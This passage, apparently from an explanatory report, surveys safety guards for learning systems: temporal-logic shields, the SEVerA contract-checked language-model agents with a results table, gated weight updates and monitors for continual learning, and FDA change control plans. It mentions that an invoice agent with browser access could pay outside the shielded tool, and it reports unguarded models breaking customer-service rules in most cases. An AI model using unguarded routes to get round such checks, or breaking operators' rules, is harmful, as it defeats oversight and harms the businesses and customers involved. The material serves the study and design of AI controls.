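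Shielding applies a similar idea to programs that learn from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues generate the guard, called a shield, from a specification in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "never" and "until". The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before each decision or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it.

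A shield often has to look ahead. Suppose a company must never overdraw its account. It has $5,000, and the bank will collect $3,000 for wages tomorrow. Paying a $2,500 invoice today would leave $2,500, which is too little to cover the wages. To find such cases, a program marks all the unsafe states, then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no new states. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state, so it would block the $2,500 payment. If the model left out the wages, the shield would let the payment through.

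For an agent that pays invoices, the payment rule is a simple shield, and asking the user is the backup. The designer also has to put every route to the bank behind the shield. If the agent can open the bank's website in a browser, a check on the payment tool won't stop it from paying there.

### A guard around a language model

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines an update gate with guards at run time. A language model writes agent programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and each model call in a program has a contract. When the program runs, a checker examines up to five model outputs and returns the first that meets the contract. If none does, the program uses a fallback that the verifier has already proved correct.

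Everything the call returns therefore satisfies the contract, whatever the model's weights are. The verifier uses this fact to prove that the whole program meets its specification, and the program enters the pool of candidates only after this proof succeeds. Further training can change the weights without requiring a new proof.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service, where the agent had to follow rules about refunds, bookings and identity checks. A checker examined each tool call before it took effect. All the agents in the table used Qwen3-8B, a small language model.

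| Agent | Retail: broke a rule | Retail: resolved the request | Airline: broke a rule | Airline: resolved the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76.3% | 11.3% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| Hand-written agent with guard | 0% | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% |
| Generated program without guard | 10.3% | 49.4% | 25.5% | 44.7% |
| Generated program with guard | 0% | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% |

The guard made the generated programs safer and more useful, but a retail request took 212 seconds on average, compared with 147 for the model alone. The model's weights didn't change in this test, but they did in another, where the agent had to write mathematical expressions in a fixed format. Training raised the agent's accuracy from 53.2 to 66.0 per cent, and the agent broke no format rules before or after training.

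The zeros follow from the guard's design if the written policy is complete and the checker, the fallback and the translation from Dafny to Python are correct. The guard doesn't ensure that the agent is useful, since nearly half the requests remained unresolved.

### Systems that keep learning in use

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) combines these methods in a design for software the US Navy wants for tracking aircraft on ships' decks. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that continues to learn. The active weights replace the reserved ones only if they meet the safety and performance standards and the reserved ones either fail those standards or perform worse. A person must also approve the change unless the operator has turned off that requirement.

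A monitor checks the network on stored test images for signs of forgetting. On live images it relies on signs of confidence, because it can't measure accuracy without labels. It can alert the user, start retraining or shut the system down.

Goodman and colleagues tested the design on rotated images of digits. A network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees was right every time between 10 and 20 degrees but only 22 per cent of the time between 90 and 120. Retraining helped only when the rotation changed slowly. They did not test the component that would certify future behaviour, leaving that for later work.

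The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its approach to pre-planned updates of medical devices that use AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker's plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and install them, and their possible effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The maker can then install the covered updates without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), but some other changes still need one.

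For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and install a version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on fresh cases. A plan that compared each version only with the one before could still allow bio-creep, so the maker would also need to limit how much accuracy can fall in total from the originally approved version. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding.
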